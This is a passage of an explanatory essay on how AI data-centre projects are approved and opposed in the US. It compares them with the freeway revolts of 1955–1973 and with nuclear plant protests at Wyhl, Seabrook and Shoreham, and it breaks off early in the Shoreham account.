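# Freeway revolts, nuclear protests and the Three Gorges Dam as precedents for opposition to AI data centres

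## How large projects get built, and what it means to stall one

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have run them for decades with little notice from the neighbours, but the sites now being built for artificial intelligence (AI) are far larger. Very large sites are called hyperscale data centres, and New York's 2026 order on them sets the threshold at 50 megawatts of electricity demand. Some planned campuses would need more than 1,000 megawatts, about what a million households use, and cover more than 1,000 acres, according to the Great Plains Institute's *Aligning Data Centers with Sustainability Goals* (2026), a guide for local governments.

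Communities across the United States are blocking or delaying data centres and the power plants that developers want to build for them. Three older conflicts seem useful for judging how far this opposition can go, but they ended differently. In the American freeway revolts, from the 1950s to the early 1970s, city residents forced officials to cancel planned urban motorways. Opponents of nuclear power kept some reactors from going into service. In China, the government moved more than a million people for the Three Gorges Dam and finished it. People can choose whichever precedent supports their view of data centres, so the comparison has to start with what a project needs before anyone can build it.

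### From a land option to a building

A large American data centre passes through six steps. Their order varies and several overlap.

| Step | Who decides | Where residents can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Landowner and developer, by private contract | No formal opening; public records requests, local news |
| Zoning | Elected council or county board; staff alone if the use is by right | Hearing, council vote, sometimes a referendum or lawsuit |
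| Tax terms | State agency for state taxes, usually the council for local ones | Council meeting, if the terms are public by then |
| Air and water permits | Mostly state agencies | Written comments, appeals |
| Grid connection | Utility or regional grid operator | State hearings on electricity prices |
| Construction | Local building staff | Lawsuits, complaints to inspectors |

A developer needs enough land, a high-voltage transmission line with spare capacity, fibre-optic cable, and a water source if it plans to cool with water, according to the University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026). A broker often finds the site. Wicks, in *data center development*, a practitioner's blog, describes brokers who check a parcel's land and power, take an option on it and offer it to data-centre companies. An option gives its holder the right to buy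 at an agreed price for a limited time. It costs much less than the land, so a developer can hold one or more sites without committing to buy them.

Neighbours usually know nothing of this. The Great Plains Institute warns that developers commonly ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and that some send third-party companies to look for land, so even the planning staff may not know who the owner will be. Levy (2026), in *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, reported for the Associated Press that state, county, city and utility officials in Hermantown, Minnesota, knew about a proposed campus for a year before residents did. Emails showing this came out only after an environmental group filed a public records request. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, matched 2,191 projects with local restrictions, and argues that a council that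 hears objections before it grants permits is deciding whether the project gets built at all, while one that hears them afterwards tends to end up discussing terms.

Local zoning law divides land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. A developer with a site in a farming district, for example, generally needs a rezoning, which changes the uses allowed on that land. The elected council or county board votes on the rezoning after a public hearing, and residents have the most power at this stage. Levy reported that developers in Matthews, North Carolina, pulled their project from the agenda after the mayor told them it faced unanimous defeat, although the project would have funded half the city's budget.

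By-right development needs no such vote. If the ordinance already allows data centres in a district and the plans meet its written standards, the project goes ahead without a hearing or discretionary review (National League of Cities, 2025). Conditional uses are an intermediate case, which the ordinance permits on stated conditions, typically after a hearing. Loudoun County, Virginia, allowed data centres by right in some districts and by mid-2026 was amending its ordinance to end that. By-right development also saves the time a rezoning takes, which in Maryland is 12 to 24 months, according to Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026). The steps that follow are a preliminary plan (12 to 18 months), a site plan (6 to 9), engineering plans (6 to 9) and grading and building permits (3 to 5 together). With a rezoning, the whole process takes 39 to 65 months.

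Councils cannot always refuse a data centre, even when residents oppose it. Michigan law bars a zoning ordinance from totally prohibiting a land use, with rare exceptions. Developers can also sue. A lawsuit against Saline Township, the proposed home of a 1,400-megawatt data centre, ended in October 2025 with a consent judgment, a settlement that the court enters as its ruling. State legislatures can go further through preemption, in which a higher government's law removes or limits a lower government's power to decide. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) recounts how West Virginia's legislature prohibited local regulation of data centres, citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. In states that follow Dillon's Rule, local governments have only the powers that state law expressly grants them.

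Tax terms often take shape before the zoning vote. Thirty-six states have laws authorising tax incentives for data centres (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, *The Infrastructure Equation*, 2026). Miklian reports that Waterloo, Iowa, had promised a developer tax breaks and a site for one dollar before residents found out and began pressing for a pause on new projects. Notice tends to be short even where there is a local press. In 15 counties where reporters gave the date of a coming hearing, vote or meeting, the median notice was 12 days.

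Diesel backup generators and on-site gas turbines pollute the air, so a developer may need a Clean Air Act permit before construction starts. State or local agencies issue most of these permits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Responsibility for water is more divided. Georgia's data centres typically draw from municipal systems, so the city or county must find the supply, while in Michigan a landowner needs state approval before running pumps that can withdraw 70 gallons a minute. Full environmental impact statements, the long studies that American law requires for some large projects, are unusual. Data-centre construction in Texas rarely triggers one, according to *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025). Residents can comment on major permits, but the agency decides whether the emissions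 or pumping meet a legal limit, and it can't refuse a permit simply because residents don't want the site in their town.

Grid works typically take several years longer to build than data centres (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, 2026). The utility or grid operator studies whether the new demand would endanger supply at peak hours, and if it would, the customer waits. The federal government has been trying to speed this up. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for very large customers, but left siting and construction to the states (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions*, 2026). In October it rejected most of a plan from PJM, the operator for all or part of 13 eastern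 states, partly for intruding on state jurisdiction (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). In November PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Residents have little part in this process. They can appear before the state utility commission, but Michigan's commission, for example, cannot control where anyone builds, though it can put conditions on a data centre's power contract.

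Some developers try to avoid the wait by building or restarting a power plant mainly to supply a single data centre or campus. The plant needs its own approvals, mostly from the state, and a nuclear plant also needs a federal licence.

Eminent domain, the state's power to take private land for public use in return for compensation, matters less for data centres than it did for roads and dams, because developers generally buy from willing sellers. But utilities can usually use it to obtain a strip of land for power lines from an owner who refuses to sell. The Congressional Research Service lists a 67-mile line that a utility proposed in Maryland partly because of data-centre demand.

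Once construction starts, opponents have few ways left to stop or delay a project. They can still sue, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises developers to confirm that their local approvals are final and can no longer be appealed. New local rules often come too late, because a permit lets the developer build under the rules in force on the day it was issued. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, adopted a 180-day moratorium on applications for new hyperscale sites, but two projects already in permitting continued under the old rules.

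### Four meanings of "stall"

Suppose a company wants to build a 300-megawatt campus on farmland outside Alder Falls, an invented town. Opponents could stall it in four ways.

Opponents of a data centre campus planned for farmland block it if the council refuses the rezoning and the company cancels without building a replacement. They delay it if a judge orders a fuller groundwater study and the campus opens on the same site two years late. They reroute it if the council refuses the rezoning and the company builds the same campus forty miles away in a county without zoning. They make it more expensive if the council approves it on schedule but requires quieter cooling fans and a new water main, which add $40 million.

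In Alder Falls, blocking a campus and rerouting it look the same, because the field stays undeveloped either way. Both outcomes satisfy someone worried about noise, but rerouting changes nothing for someone worried about how much electricity AI uses in total. Telling the two apart requires following the company for years, and Miklian asks for extended follow-up before anyone records a project as permanently prevented. Published tallies rarely include such follow-up. The most quoted one, from the tracking project Data Center Watch, combines proposals "blocked or delayed" in a single figure.

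Delay can also stop a project altogether. Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*, a law firm guide for developers, quotes the old saying "Time Kills Deals". In Howell Township, Michigan, a moratorium deterred a developer, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, even though the state's courts accept only short moratoria that a council adopts in good faith.

Projects also run late without opposition. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 Goldman Sachs estimate that only about 50 to 60 per cent of the data-centre capacity due in the next one to two years will arrive on time. A campus that faces protests may be late only because it is waiting for a transformer. To credit the protesters with the delay, one has to compare the campus with similar projects that nobody fought.

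### Three aims behind "reduce it"

Developers, officials and residents all talk about reducing the conflict over data centres, and the word "reduce" hides three separate aims.

A developer may want less opposition. Talking to residents earlier might achieve that, as might a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises payments or services to the host community. A state government may care more about reducing the delay that a given level of opposition causes. By-right zoning and preemption serve that aim by removing the vote that opponents could influence, though residents stay as angry as before. A third aim is to reduce the harms that cause the opposition, such as noise, exhaust, higher bills or a dry well. Planners call these losses of local quality of life disamenities.

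A measure that serves one aim can hurt another. Confidential talks keep opposition low until the documents come out, and then probably make it worse. "The secrecy just drives people crazy," a Hermantown resident told Levy. Preemption can shorten a dispute without making the generators any quieter. Payments may win over a council while the people living next to the site get nothing.

Opponents of a project share only the developer's aim of reducing harm, since they have no reason to want their own side smaller or easier to ignore. Even on harm, the agreement is partial. Miklian notes that some residents want to keep the facility out entirely, some want time to examine it, and others want better terms. Quieter fans will satisfy some of those who want better terms, but not a neighbour who wants the field left as it is or who objects to AI itself.

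### Five questions for every case

The freeways, reactors, dam and data centres differ in so many ways that a loose comparison could support almost any conclusion. Asking the same five questions about each makes the comparison more precise.

1. Who holds the decision? A council member who meets the opponents in the supermarket, and needs their votes, is in a different position from a ministry a thousand miles away. The mayor of Matthews expected every member who backed the project there to lose office.

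2. Who loses a home? Motorways and reservoirs take houses. A data centre more often takes fields and leaves the houses standing beside it. One might expect people to fight hardest, and win most often, where they stand to lose most, and Three Gorges is a strong reason to doubt the second half of that.

3. Can the project move elsewhere? A dam needs its gorge, whereas a data centre can go wherever there is land, power and fibre. Mobility gives the company a threat to use on officials who want its taxes. The threat is useless against residents who would be delighted to see it leave, and it makes rerouting the outcome to watch for.

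4. How many veto points are there? A veto point is a decision, held by a council, court, regulator or electorate, that can stop a project. Permits are a poor guide to the number. The Maryland sequence from Rodgers Consulting contains dozens of plans and approvals, most of them technical checks that a competent developer can expect to pass. What counts is how many times somebody may lawfully say no, because the developer has to get through all of those and the opponents need only one.

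5. What does delay cost the builder? The answer depends heavily on the stage. A company that holds only an option can afford to wait, and Google kept its options on a site in Luxembourg through years of suspension. Once the servers are in the building, waiting is expensive. Michigan's tax tables value such equipment at 60 per cent of its installed cost in the first year and 8 per cent by the seventh.

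## The American freeway revolts, 1955–1973

Congress began to fund the Interstate Highway System, a network of American freeways, in earnest with the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956. It planned 41,000 miles and later raised the figure to 42,500. Federal and state officials had already settled the general routes between cities in the 1940s. In 1955 the Bureau of Public Roads, the federal road agency, published maps of the intended routes inside 100 metropolitan areas, in a volume known as the Yellow Book. Most of its city maps showed several freeways meeting near the business district and a ring road further out.

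### Who chose the routes

Under the 1956 act, state highway departments chose the exact routes and built the roads. The Bureau of Public Roads approved their choices, and the federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost from a Highway Trust Fund of fuel taxes that could be spent only on roads. The act gave city councils and neighbourhoods no power to stop a route. The historian Raymond Mohl, quoted in *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022), wrote that the engineers "had complete control over freeway route locations".

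Most of these engineers had learned their trade on rural roads, where few people objected. Their 1957 design manual suggested running urban freeways through blighted districts, beside railways and rivers, and along or through parks, because land there was cheap or easy to assemble. They believed they had 13 years to finish the whole system, so they hurried. City mayors generally supported them, hoping the new roads would revive struggling downtowns.

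Demolition for one interchange in Miami cleared forty square blocks, including the Black business district and the homes of some 10,000 people, as Mohl recounts in *The Interstates and the Cities* (2008). Cleveland's expressways displaced about 19,000 people by the early 1970s. San Francisco residents began the first revolt in the late 1950s, and others followed in at least 50 cities.

The freeway revolts were well under way before the environmental politics of the 1970s. Between October 1967 and June 1968, the new federal Department of Transportation surveyed the disputes and recorded 123. The seriousness of each dispute is harder to judge. In March 1968 the federal highway administrator, Lowell Bridwell, spoke of serious problems "in at least 25 cities", and Brinkman and Lin found no systematic record of when and where people protested.

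The protests concentrated near city centres. Families near downtown already live close to jobs, so a new freeway brings them noise, exhaust and a barrier across their streets for little in return, while families in the outer suburbs get a faster drive to work. Using a model fitted to Chicago in 2000, Brinkman and Lin estimate that neighbourhood quality of life is 18 per cent lower beside a freeway, and that nearly all of this loss disappears by 2.4 miles away. In Detroit, freeway construction was associated with a 20 per cent fall in trips of 2.5 miles or less, according to a Philadelphia Fed summary of their work.

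Only a small share of the interstate mileage was contested. By April 1967 the states had completed some 24,000 miles, and most of what remained was uncontroversial rural road. Mohl estimates that the toughest unfinished urban stretches probably totalled fewer than 300 miles, less than one per cent of the system.

### Boston, from route plan to subway

Two proposed roads dominated the fight in Boston. The Inner Belt, or Interstate 695, would have looped through the inner city and across the river into Cambridge and Somerville. The Southwest Expressway would have brought Interstate 95 eight miles from suburban Canton into the South End, according to The Boston Globe's *Transformative decision a half-century ago to scrap I-95 extension still resonates* (2022). Planners had drawn up both roads in the 1940s and 1950s. The Southwest Expressway would have had eight lanes plus four breakdown lanes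 and removed about a thousand homes, in a city that had built 109 low-income and 1,200 moderate-income units the previous year.

Residents of Cambridgeport organised against the road with their parish priests, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined them when a new version of the route would have blocked the university's expansion, according to the Cambridge Historical Society. Tip O'Neill, the local congressman, called the road "a China Wall" in a letter to the federal highway administrator. Through the 1960s the opponents won delays and new studies, but no cancellation.

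In January 1969 the governor, John Volpe, left to become President Nixon's transportation secretary, and his deputy Francis Sargent took over. Sargent had been the state's commissioner of public works and had firmly supported the road programme. Within days more than 2,000 people rallied on Boston Common, among them Sargent's son, according to the Leventhal Map Center's *Visualizing Change in Boston Activism Over Time*. The crowd booed Sargent. The federal highway historian Weingroff reports in *Busting the Trust* (2013) that Sargent listened to the complaints and then promised, "Never, never will this administration make decisions that place people below concrete."

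A year later, in a television address on 11 February 1970, Sargent refused to approve a $5.5 million route study because it would cover where to build expressways but not whether to build them. He ordered a cheaper one that would cover both questions. The Boston Transportation Planning Review (1973), the official study that came out of his decision, reprinted the address. The state already owned three-quarters of the land in the Southwest corridor. Sargent halted the demolition of 475 habitable homes there and stopped the state from buying more property unless the owners asked or the buildings were unsafe.

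Sargent's pause was narrower than the moratorium people usually remember, which covered all freeway building inside Route 128, the existing ring road. He called a general halt irresponsible, and in the same speech he ordered the immediate completion of Interstate 93 through Somerville and Charlestown, which was also on his list of controversial roads. The pause therefore protected only some neighbourhoods.

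Volpe, who had championed the Inner Belt as governor, agreed in Washington to fund the new study. Mohl thinks this essentially killed the road. The study included technical help for neighbourhoods that wanted to draw up their own alternatives, according to History Cambridge's *A Brief History*. In December 1971 Sargent dropped every eight-lane design and declared the Inner Belt routes through Cambridge and Somerville "officially dead". He said this was because federal rules on rehousing displaced families made them impossible to build. This may have been partly tactical, because in the next sentence he asked for equivalent highway money to spend elsewhere in the state. On 30 November 1972 he cancelled what was left of the Inner Belt, along with the Southwest Expressway. The state gave up 25 miles of highway, according to The West End Museum's *The Inner Belt*.

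Massachusetts also stood to lose federal money. Interstate funds could be spent only on Interstates, so a state that cancelled a segment lost hundreds of millions of dollars and the jobs that went with them. Sargent wanted to spend the money on transit, but his plan needed the state legislature's approval. The Harvard Crimson's *Sargent Offers Transit Plans* (1972) reported that the state Senate president opposed a halt to highway building. The plan also needed a change in federal law. Sargent and his transportation secretary, Alan Altshuler, had backed a clause in the 1972 highway bill that would have let states exchange an unwanted urban Interstate for transit funding. Congressional negotiators removed the clause, and the bill then died because too few members were still in Washington to vote on it.

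So when Sargent cancelled the roads, he had no legal right to the money. Congress authorised the exchange in August 1973, more than eight months later. Boston made the country's first request in March 1974, and federal officials approved it within two months. The state spent most of the money on transit. Sunken subway and commuter-rail lines now run where the Southwest Expressway would have gone, as TransitCenter describes in *Decisions Touching the Lives of All of Us*.

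### The laws, one by one

Sargent could cite federal rules that had not existed in 1956. Congress and federal officials had added them gradually, and only some gave anyone the power to reject a highway.

From 1958, federal law required at least one public hearing for each project and a study of its economic effects. Residents could speak, but the state highway department could still build the road over their objections. In 1968 the Federal Highway Administration strengthened the rule by requiring two hearings, one on the corridor and another on the design. It also let opponents appeal a route, which held up land purchases or construction until the Department of Transportation had finished its review. The appeal gave federal administrators an opportunity to reject the road. State highway officials almost uniformly opposed the change.

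The 1962 highway act told states to plan urban roads jointly with local governments. After 1 July 1965, federal officials could not approve a highway project in an urban area of more than 50,000 people without such joint planning. In principle, this requirement could be used to block projects, but the state highway agencies ran the planning and wanted Interstates. Weingroff concludes that the rule had little effect on the disputes. Opponents could, however, cite it in court.

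The opening of the Department of Transportation in April 1967 probably mattered more than either of these, because it moved the final say on Interstate locations from the Bureau of Public Roads to a cabinet secretary. The first secretary, Alan Boyd, was a lawyer with no engineering training who told audiences that the freeway revolts had been "a good thing". He had regional officials send monthly reports on trouble spots. In January 1969, days before leaving office, he removed the Three Sisters Bridge and another Washington freeway from the Interstate map.

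Volpe, a former building contractor, cancelled more roads than Boyd had, though highway lobbyists had expected him to be more sympathetic to them. In 1969 he stopped the Riverfront Expressway in New Orleans, which would have run between the French Quarter and the Mississippi. Opponents had already sued, and a department lawyer had warned him that the litigation could cause long delays. Mohl argues from cases like this that historians have given protesters too much credit and sympathetic federal officials too little. The influence of the two groups is hard to separate, since the officials were reacting to the protests and lawsuits.

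The courts became involved in the freeway disputes through laws protecting parks. Engineers had favoured routes through parks because they required demolishing few houses. Two laws passed in 1966 restricted this practice. The better known, Section 4(f) of the act that created the Department of Transportation, bars the secretary from approving a road through a public park if there is a "feasible and prudent" alternative. Because the secretary decided whether a road met this test, the department was judging its own projects.

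In Memphis, the department's planned route for Interstate 40 ran through Overton Park, one of the largest urban wilderness parks in the country. Citizens to Preserve Overton Park sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court. In 1971 the Court questioned whether the department had properly considered the alternatives and sent the case back to a lower court. The ruling did not forbid the road, but the department now had to justify its decision in front of a judge, and Volpe cancelled the 3.7-mile stretch. The statute, by then five years old, began to constrain the department when outsiders could challenge in court how the secretary had applied it. The ruling also made it easier for citizens to challenge federal agencies on matters well beyond highways.

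The effect in Boston was immediate. In June 1972 Sargent had to choose a route for Interstate 95 north of the city, either through Lynn Woods or along the existing Route 1. He explained that under Section 4(f) the decision was not purely the state's. The law ruled out the route through the woods because his planners had found an alternative that spared them.

Congress wrote no equivalent protection for houses, but it did give displaced families help with moving. The 1962 act required relocation assistance from 1965 onwards, and the 1968 highway act required states to have decent, safe replacement housing ready before they took anyone's property. "If we can't find housing, we can't build highways," Bridwell said in 1968. The Uniform Relocation Assistance Act of 1970 added more requirements. The housing rule created an unusual veto point that depended on the local housing market. A city with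 empty flats could satisfy the rule, but Sargent said that Boston, which had a housing shortage, could not. States applied the rules unevenly, and there never seemed to be enough replacement housing for everyone who lost a home.

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required an environmental study for major federally funded projects. Opponents could ask a court to hold up a road whose study was missing or poor, and Mohl calls the act the most effective legal weapon the freeway fighters had. But Boyd and Volpe had cancelled the Three Sisters Bridge and the New Orleans expressway before the act existed, and the 123 revolts in the 1967–68 survey also predated it.

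The last change, in 1973, allowed a highway to be swapped for transit. A governor and local officials could ask the secretary to withdraw an urban segment, provided that the system still connected without it and nobody planned a toll road in its place. They then received an equivalent sum for transit projects. States could always decline to build a freeway, but before the swap they lost federal money worth nine-tenths of its cost if they did.

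Altshuler, who had lobbied for the change, later gave an unflattering account of why Congress agreed. He said highway supporters wanted to send these quarrels back to local politicians and keep the Trust Fund intact, and he described the protesters and transit advocates as "minority actors who achieved influence largely by maximizing their nuisance potential". Federal spending fits his account. In the three years after the act, Washington spent about $1 billion on transit under its main provisions and $19 billion from the Trust Fund on highways.

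### How far the roads moved from the plan

Brinkman and Lin used the Yellow Book, the 1955 freeway plan, to check whether the revolts changed freeway routes. They divided 50 metropolitan areas into census tracts, which are neighbourhood-sized statistical areas. For each tract they measured the distance to the nearest planned freeway and to the nearest Interstate that the state built. They then calculated the correlation between the two distances, comparing tracts only within the same metropolitan area. If the engineers had built exactly what they planned, the correlation would be 1.

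| Tracts | Nearest Interstate opened 1955–57 | Nearest Interstate opened by 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| All | above 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Within 10 miles of the city centre | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The freeways that were built departed from the plan most near city centres, and the departures grew over time. Suburban freeways roughly followed the plan. This is what we would expect if inner-city protests were diverting or stopping routes.

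There are other possible explanations. States might have built the easy segments first and left the awkward ones, which would have strayed from the plan anyway. Brinkman and Lin reply that nobody in 1956 foresaw the revolts, and that states were racing to finish everything. This answers part of the objection, but the federal historian they rely on also says that many states began with rural mileage because it was easier. The correlation in city centres was also only 0.85 for the very earliest roads, before there was much protest. Distances near downtown are short, so a small shift in a route probably lowers the correlation more there than in the suburbs. The fall from 0.85 to 0.68 is therefore better evidence of the revolts than the gap between centre and suburb, but the link is still indirect because there is no record of protests to compare with the map.

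To see where the later freeways went, Brinkman and Lin compared the 1950 characteristics of tracts that did and did not get one, year by year, across 14,930 tracts. They controlled for distance to the centre and features such as slope, rivers and old railway lines. Routes in the 1955 plan were not clearly more likely to run through Black neighbourhoods. By 1966, an all-Black neighbourhood was more than 6 percentage points more likely to have a freeway than an all-white one with similar density, income and schooling. The effect of education was steadier. By 1967, a neighbourhood whose share of college graduates was one standard deviation above the local average was 3.7 points less likely to have a freeway. Dense neighbourhoods also became less likely to get one, while tracts beside old railway lines became more likely. Income and house values made little difference after accounting for race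 and education.

These gaps are sizeable, given that only 26 per cent of all the tracts had a freeway by 1993. The estimate for education is firm, but the one for race is less certain and only just statistically significant even in the 1993 data.

Brinkman and Lin suggest that better-educated residents made more use of the new hearings and legal rights, but the timing fits this poorly. The education gap had stopped growing by about 1967, before the two-hearing rule, the replacement-housing rule and the environmental act, and the roads open by then had been planned years earlier. Cheap land seems a better explanation for much of the gap. Broadstreet's *Infrastructure Revolts!*, an essay on this study and the cost research below, cites work on Detroit in which poorer neighbourhoods got the Interstates because their land cost less to buy and clearing it reduced the future tax base less. Informal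 influence that never appears in hearing records may account for some of the rest.

The pattern is clearer in individual cases than in the regressions. In Washington, planners moved the North Central Freeway from an upscale white district to a low-income Black one. In 1968 Boyd publicly objected that officials could not keep taking "the property of poor people" and leaving everybody else alone. Residents who block a road do not decide where it goes instead. Similarly, when a town rejects a data centre, the developer may look for a place less able to refuse.

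### What the remaining miles cost

Opposition can also make a project more expensive. Freeways offer unusually good evidence on this, because a mile of Interstate built in 1985 was supposed to do roughly the same job as one built in 1960. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, compared each state's spending on new construction with the miles it opened. After inflation, spending per mile more than tripled from the 1960s to the 1980s, with the increase starting around 1970. This does not seem to be because states left the hardest miles until last, since accounting for terrain, water and population density hardly changed the result. Wages and materials prices also explain little of the increase, since they barely rose in real terms.

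Rising incomes and house prices account statistically for about half of the increase. This may be because richer people want better roads and will pay for them, or because they are better at making officials listen. The estimate of a half comes from applying the pre-1970 relationship between income and cost to the later growth in income. But when Brooks and Liscow estimated the relationship separately for each period, they found no statistically significant link before 1970 and a strong one afterwards. They acknowledge that the two methods disagree.

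Brooks and Liscow prefer to explain the cost increase by what they call "citizen voice", meaning the new laws, court rulings and organised movements that let residents press their objections on the government. They measured it by the number of court cases per head that contain the phrase "land use". Growth in that number accounts for between a quarter and 38 per cent of the cost increase; the 2021 version of the study gives both figures. But many other things also grew in the 1970s, and lawsuits about land use are a distant proxy for disputes over freeways. In the version published in 2023, they still call this part of the evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

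Brooks and Liscow's best illustration is Interstate 696 in the Detroit suburbs. The state built one leg in the 1960s with little resistance. The other would have split a largely Jewish community, whose members fought it for decades with lawsuits and the new statutes. Michigan opened it in the 1980s at triple the cost. The whole leg lies below ground level, with noise walls along most of it and three 700-foot plazas above it, and the state hired a rabbi to advise on the design. Brooks and Liscow leave open whether the money was well spent, which depends on how much one values keeping a neighbourhood intact.

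The state could afford to give way because it paid so little of the bill. The federal government covered 90 per cent, with no fixed cap on the cost of an approved route, and a state could generally spend more by building more slowly. Delay hurt drivers and federal taxpayers far more than it hurt the state. In 1956 federal officials expected the system to take 13 years and cost $192 billion in 2016 dollars, but it took more than 40 years and cost $504 billion.

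### Stopped, moved and built anyway

Between 1974 and 1989 federal officials approved 50 withdrawals under the 1973 act, covering 343 miles of Interstate in 21 states, according to Weingroff. That is about 0.8 per cent of the system. The figure understates what opponents blocked because it leaves out roads that Boyd and Volpe had already cancelled, such as the New Orleans expressway. Activists in Washington helped to stop nearly all of the 38 miles planned for the capital, including an inner loop that would have required demolishing 65,000 homes.

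Opposition only rerouted or delayed some roads. Lawsuits delayed construction of Interstate 66, west of Washington, until the late 1970s, but the state then built it, well away from its 1955 line. In Boston, Interstate 95 traffic goes around the city on Route 128. When Volpe cancelled the Riverfront Expressway, he moved its money to another freeway across the Mississippi, but that one was never built either.

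Most of the system went ahead, and more than half of its miles opened in the 1960s. The families in Miami and the Bronx lost their homes before Section 4(f) or the swaps existed. Others lost even with the laws in place. A committee from North Nashville, a Black neighbourhood, challenged Interstate 40 in the federal courts without success. A few years later, the Overton Park group in Memphis, also in Tennessee, stopped the same highway from crossing a park.

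## Protests against nuclear power plants: Wyhl, Seabrook and Shoreham

American freeway opponents mostly won by persuading the officials who chose the routes, or by suing them under laws that Congress had recently passed. Opponents of nuclear power in the United States mostly faced electric utilities, which were local monopolies with prices set by state commissions. A utility borrowed heavily to build a plant and could not charge for its electricity until the plant ran.

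In 1975, demonstrators occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, West Germany, and the utility never built there. At Seabrook, New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters in 1977, but one of the two planned reactors opened in 1990. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, also drew protests. The utility finished the reactor, then agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar.

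### Wyhl: occupied and never built

Wyhl is a village of about 4,000 people near the Rhine, in the state of Baden-Württemberg. Planners first mentioned it as a reactor site in 1971. In a local vote in January 1975, 55 per cent of voters supported selling the land to the utility. Much of the opposition came from across the river in France and from the surrounding villages, where wine-growers feared that steam from the cooling towers would bring fog.

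Work at Wyhl began in February 1975, and opponents occupied the site the next day. Police cleared them out with water cannon. A few days later a crowd of about 28,000 gathered and retook the site, and protesters stayed for about eight months, until talks with the state government were under way.

The occupation stopped work on the site but did not settle whether the utility could build. In 1977 an administrative court in Freiburg withdrew the permit because the design had no shell to contain a burst reactor vessel. In 1982 a higher court in Mannheim overruled it and allowed construction. The dispute ended in 1983, when the state premier, Lothar Späth, announced that the region would not need the plant for another decade. By then West German electricity demand was growing much more slowly than planners had expected when they chose the site. The protesters had delayed the plant for eight years,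 during which the case for it weakened. The utility had barely broken ground, so giving up cost it far less than abandoning a half-built reactor would have.

In 1975, around 15,000 people joined a similar occupation at Kaiseraugst, near Basel in Switzerland, which lasted eleven weeks. The backers of the planned nuclear plant abandoned the project in 1988.

### Who could refuse an American reactor

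Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, only the federal government can regulate the radiation safety of nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has held that responsibility since 1975 and issues reactor licences. A state cannot refuse a reactor over fears of a meltdown.

States control the economics of nuclear power. They set the utility's prices and decide whether its customers need another power station, and many required a certificate of need before construction. By the end of 1982, state authorities had forced the cancellation of six reactors by refusing this certificate, according to *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency. The usual grounds were that demand was too low, that another source would be cheaper, or that the utility could not raise the money. The agency gave little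 weight to the last reason, because a commission that wanted the plant could let the utility charge enough to pay for it.

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the federal government solved the problems of reprocessing spent fuel and disposing of nuclear waste. San Diego's utility needed an exemption for its planned Sundesert plant and gave up in 1978, after spending $100 million. Two other utilities challenged the law, arguing that the federal government had taken over all regulation of nuclear power. In April 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. It held that a state could not regulate radiation safety but could stop new plants for economic reasons. California had argued that unsolved waste disposal might make reactors expensive or force them to shut. The Court declined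 to search for hidden motives, so a legislature that also feared radiation could still ban new reactors if it relied on economic reasons.

A day earlier, the Court had ruled against residents near Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, who wanted the NRC to weigh the psychological harm of restarting a reactor there. The justices unanimously held that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require the agency to do so.

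The fear came from the accident of 28 March 1979, when Three Mile Island's second reactor partly melted down. Afterwards the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and began requiring an adequate plan for evacuating the surrounding area before it would grant one. The police, school buses and roads needed for an evacuation belong to states and counties, so in practice a federal safety licence now depended partly on the cooperation of local governments that had no authority over safety.

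### Seabrook: half built, a decade late

Public Service Company of New Hampshire began building two reactors at Seabrook, on the coast about 40 miles north of Boston, in July 1976. Opponents formed the Clamshell Alliance that year and decided to occupy the site, as protesters had done successfully at Wyhl. At the start of May 1977 police arrested 1,414 protesters there, one of the largest mass arrests in American history. The state held them in jails and National Guard armouries for up to 12 days, then released the last 550 without bail because keeping them cost too much.

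The arrests made Seabrook famous but did not stop construction. The governor supported the plant, the company had its construction permit, and the protesters had no vote or lawsuit that could revoke it.

Electricity bills gave the opponents more leverage. In 1978 New Hampshire voters replaced the governor with Hugh Gallen, who had campaigned against charging customers for an unfinished plant, and in 1979 the legislature banned such charges. The company had to keep borrowing. By June 1982 it had spent $600 million to $700 million on the second reactor, which was 15 per cent complete, and the Energy Information Administration listed it among 13 reactors at risk of cancellation. The company stopped work on the reactor for good in 1984.

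Seabrook's first reactor was ready in 1986, but part of the ten-mile evacuation zone lay in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to submit an evacuation plan. In January 1988 the company went bankrupt. By then the NRC had changed its rules so that it could license a plant based on the utility's own evacuation plan, and the reactor entered service in August 1990. Building it cost about $20 billion in 2025 dollars.

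Seabrook's opponents therefore helped delay one reactor by years and raise its cost. It is less clear that they stopped the second, which the company might have dropped anyway for lack of money.

### Shoreham: the veto outside the licence

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced plans for a nuclear plant in 1965. It soon chose a site at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, and expected to open the plant in 1973 at a cost of $65 million to $75 million, according to Newsday. It then enlarged the design, bought land for another plant at Lloyd Harbor and planned two more at Jamesport, but never built the three additional plants. Each of these moves drew criticism and caused delay, and construction at Shoreham did not begin until the early 1970s.

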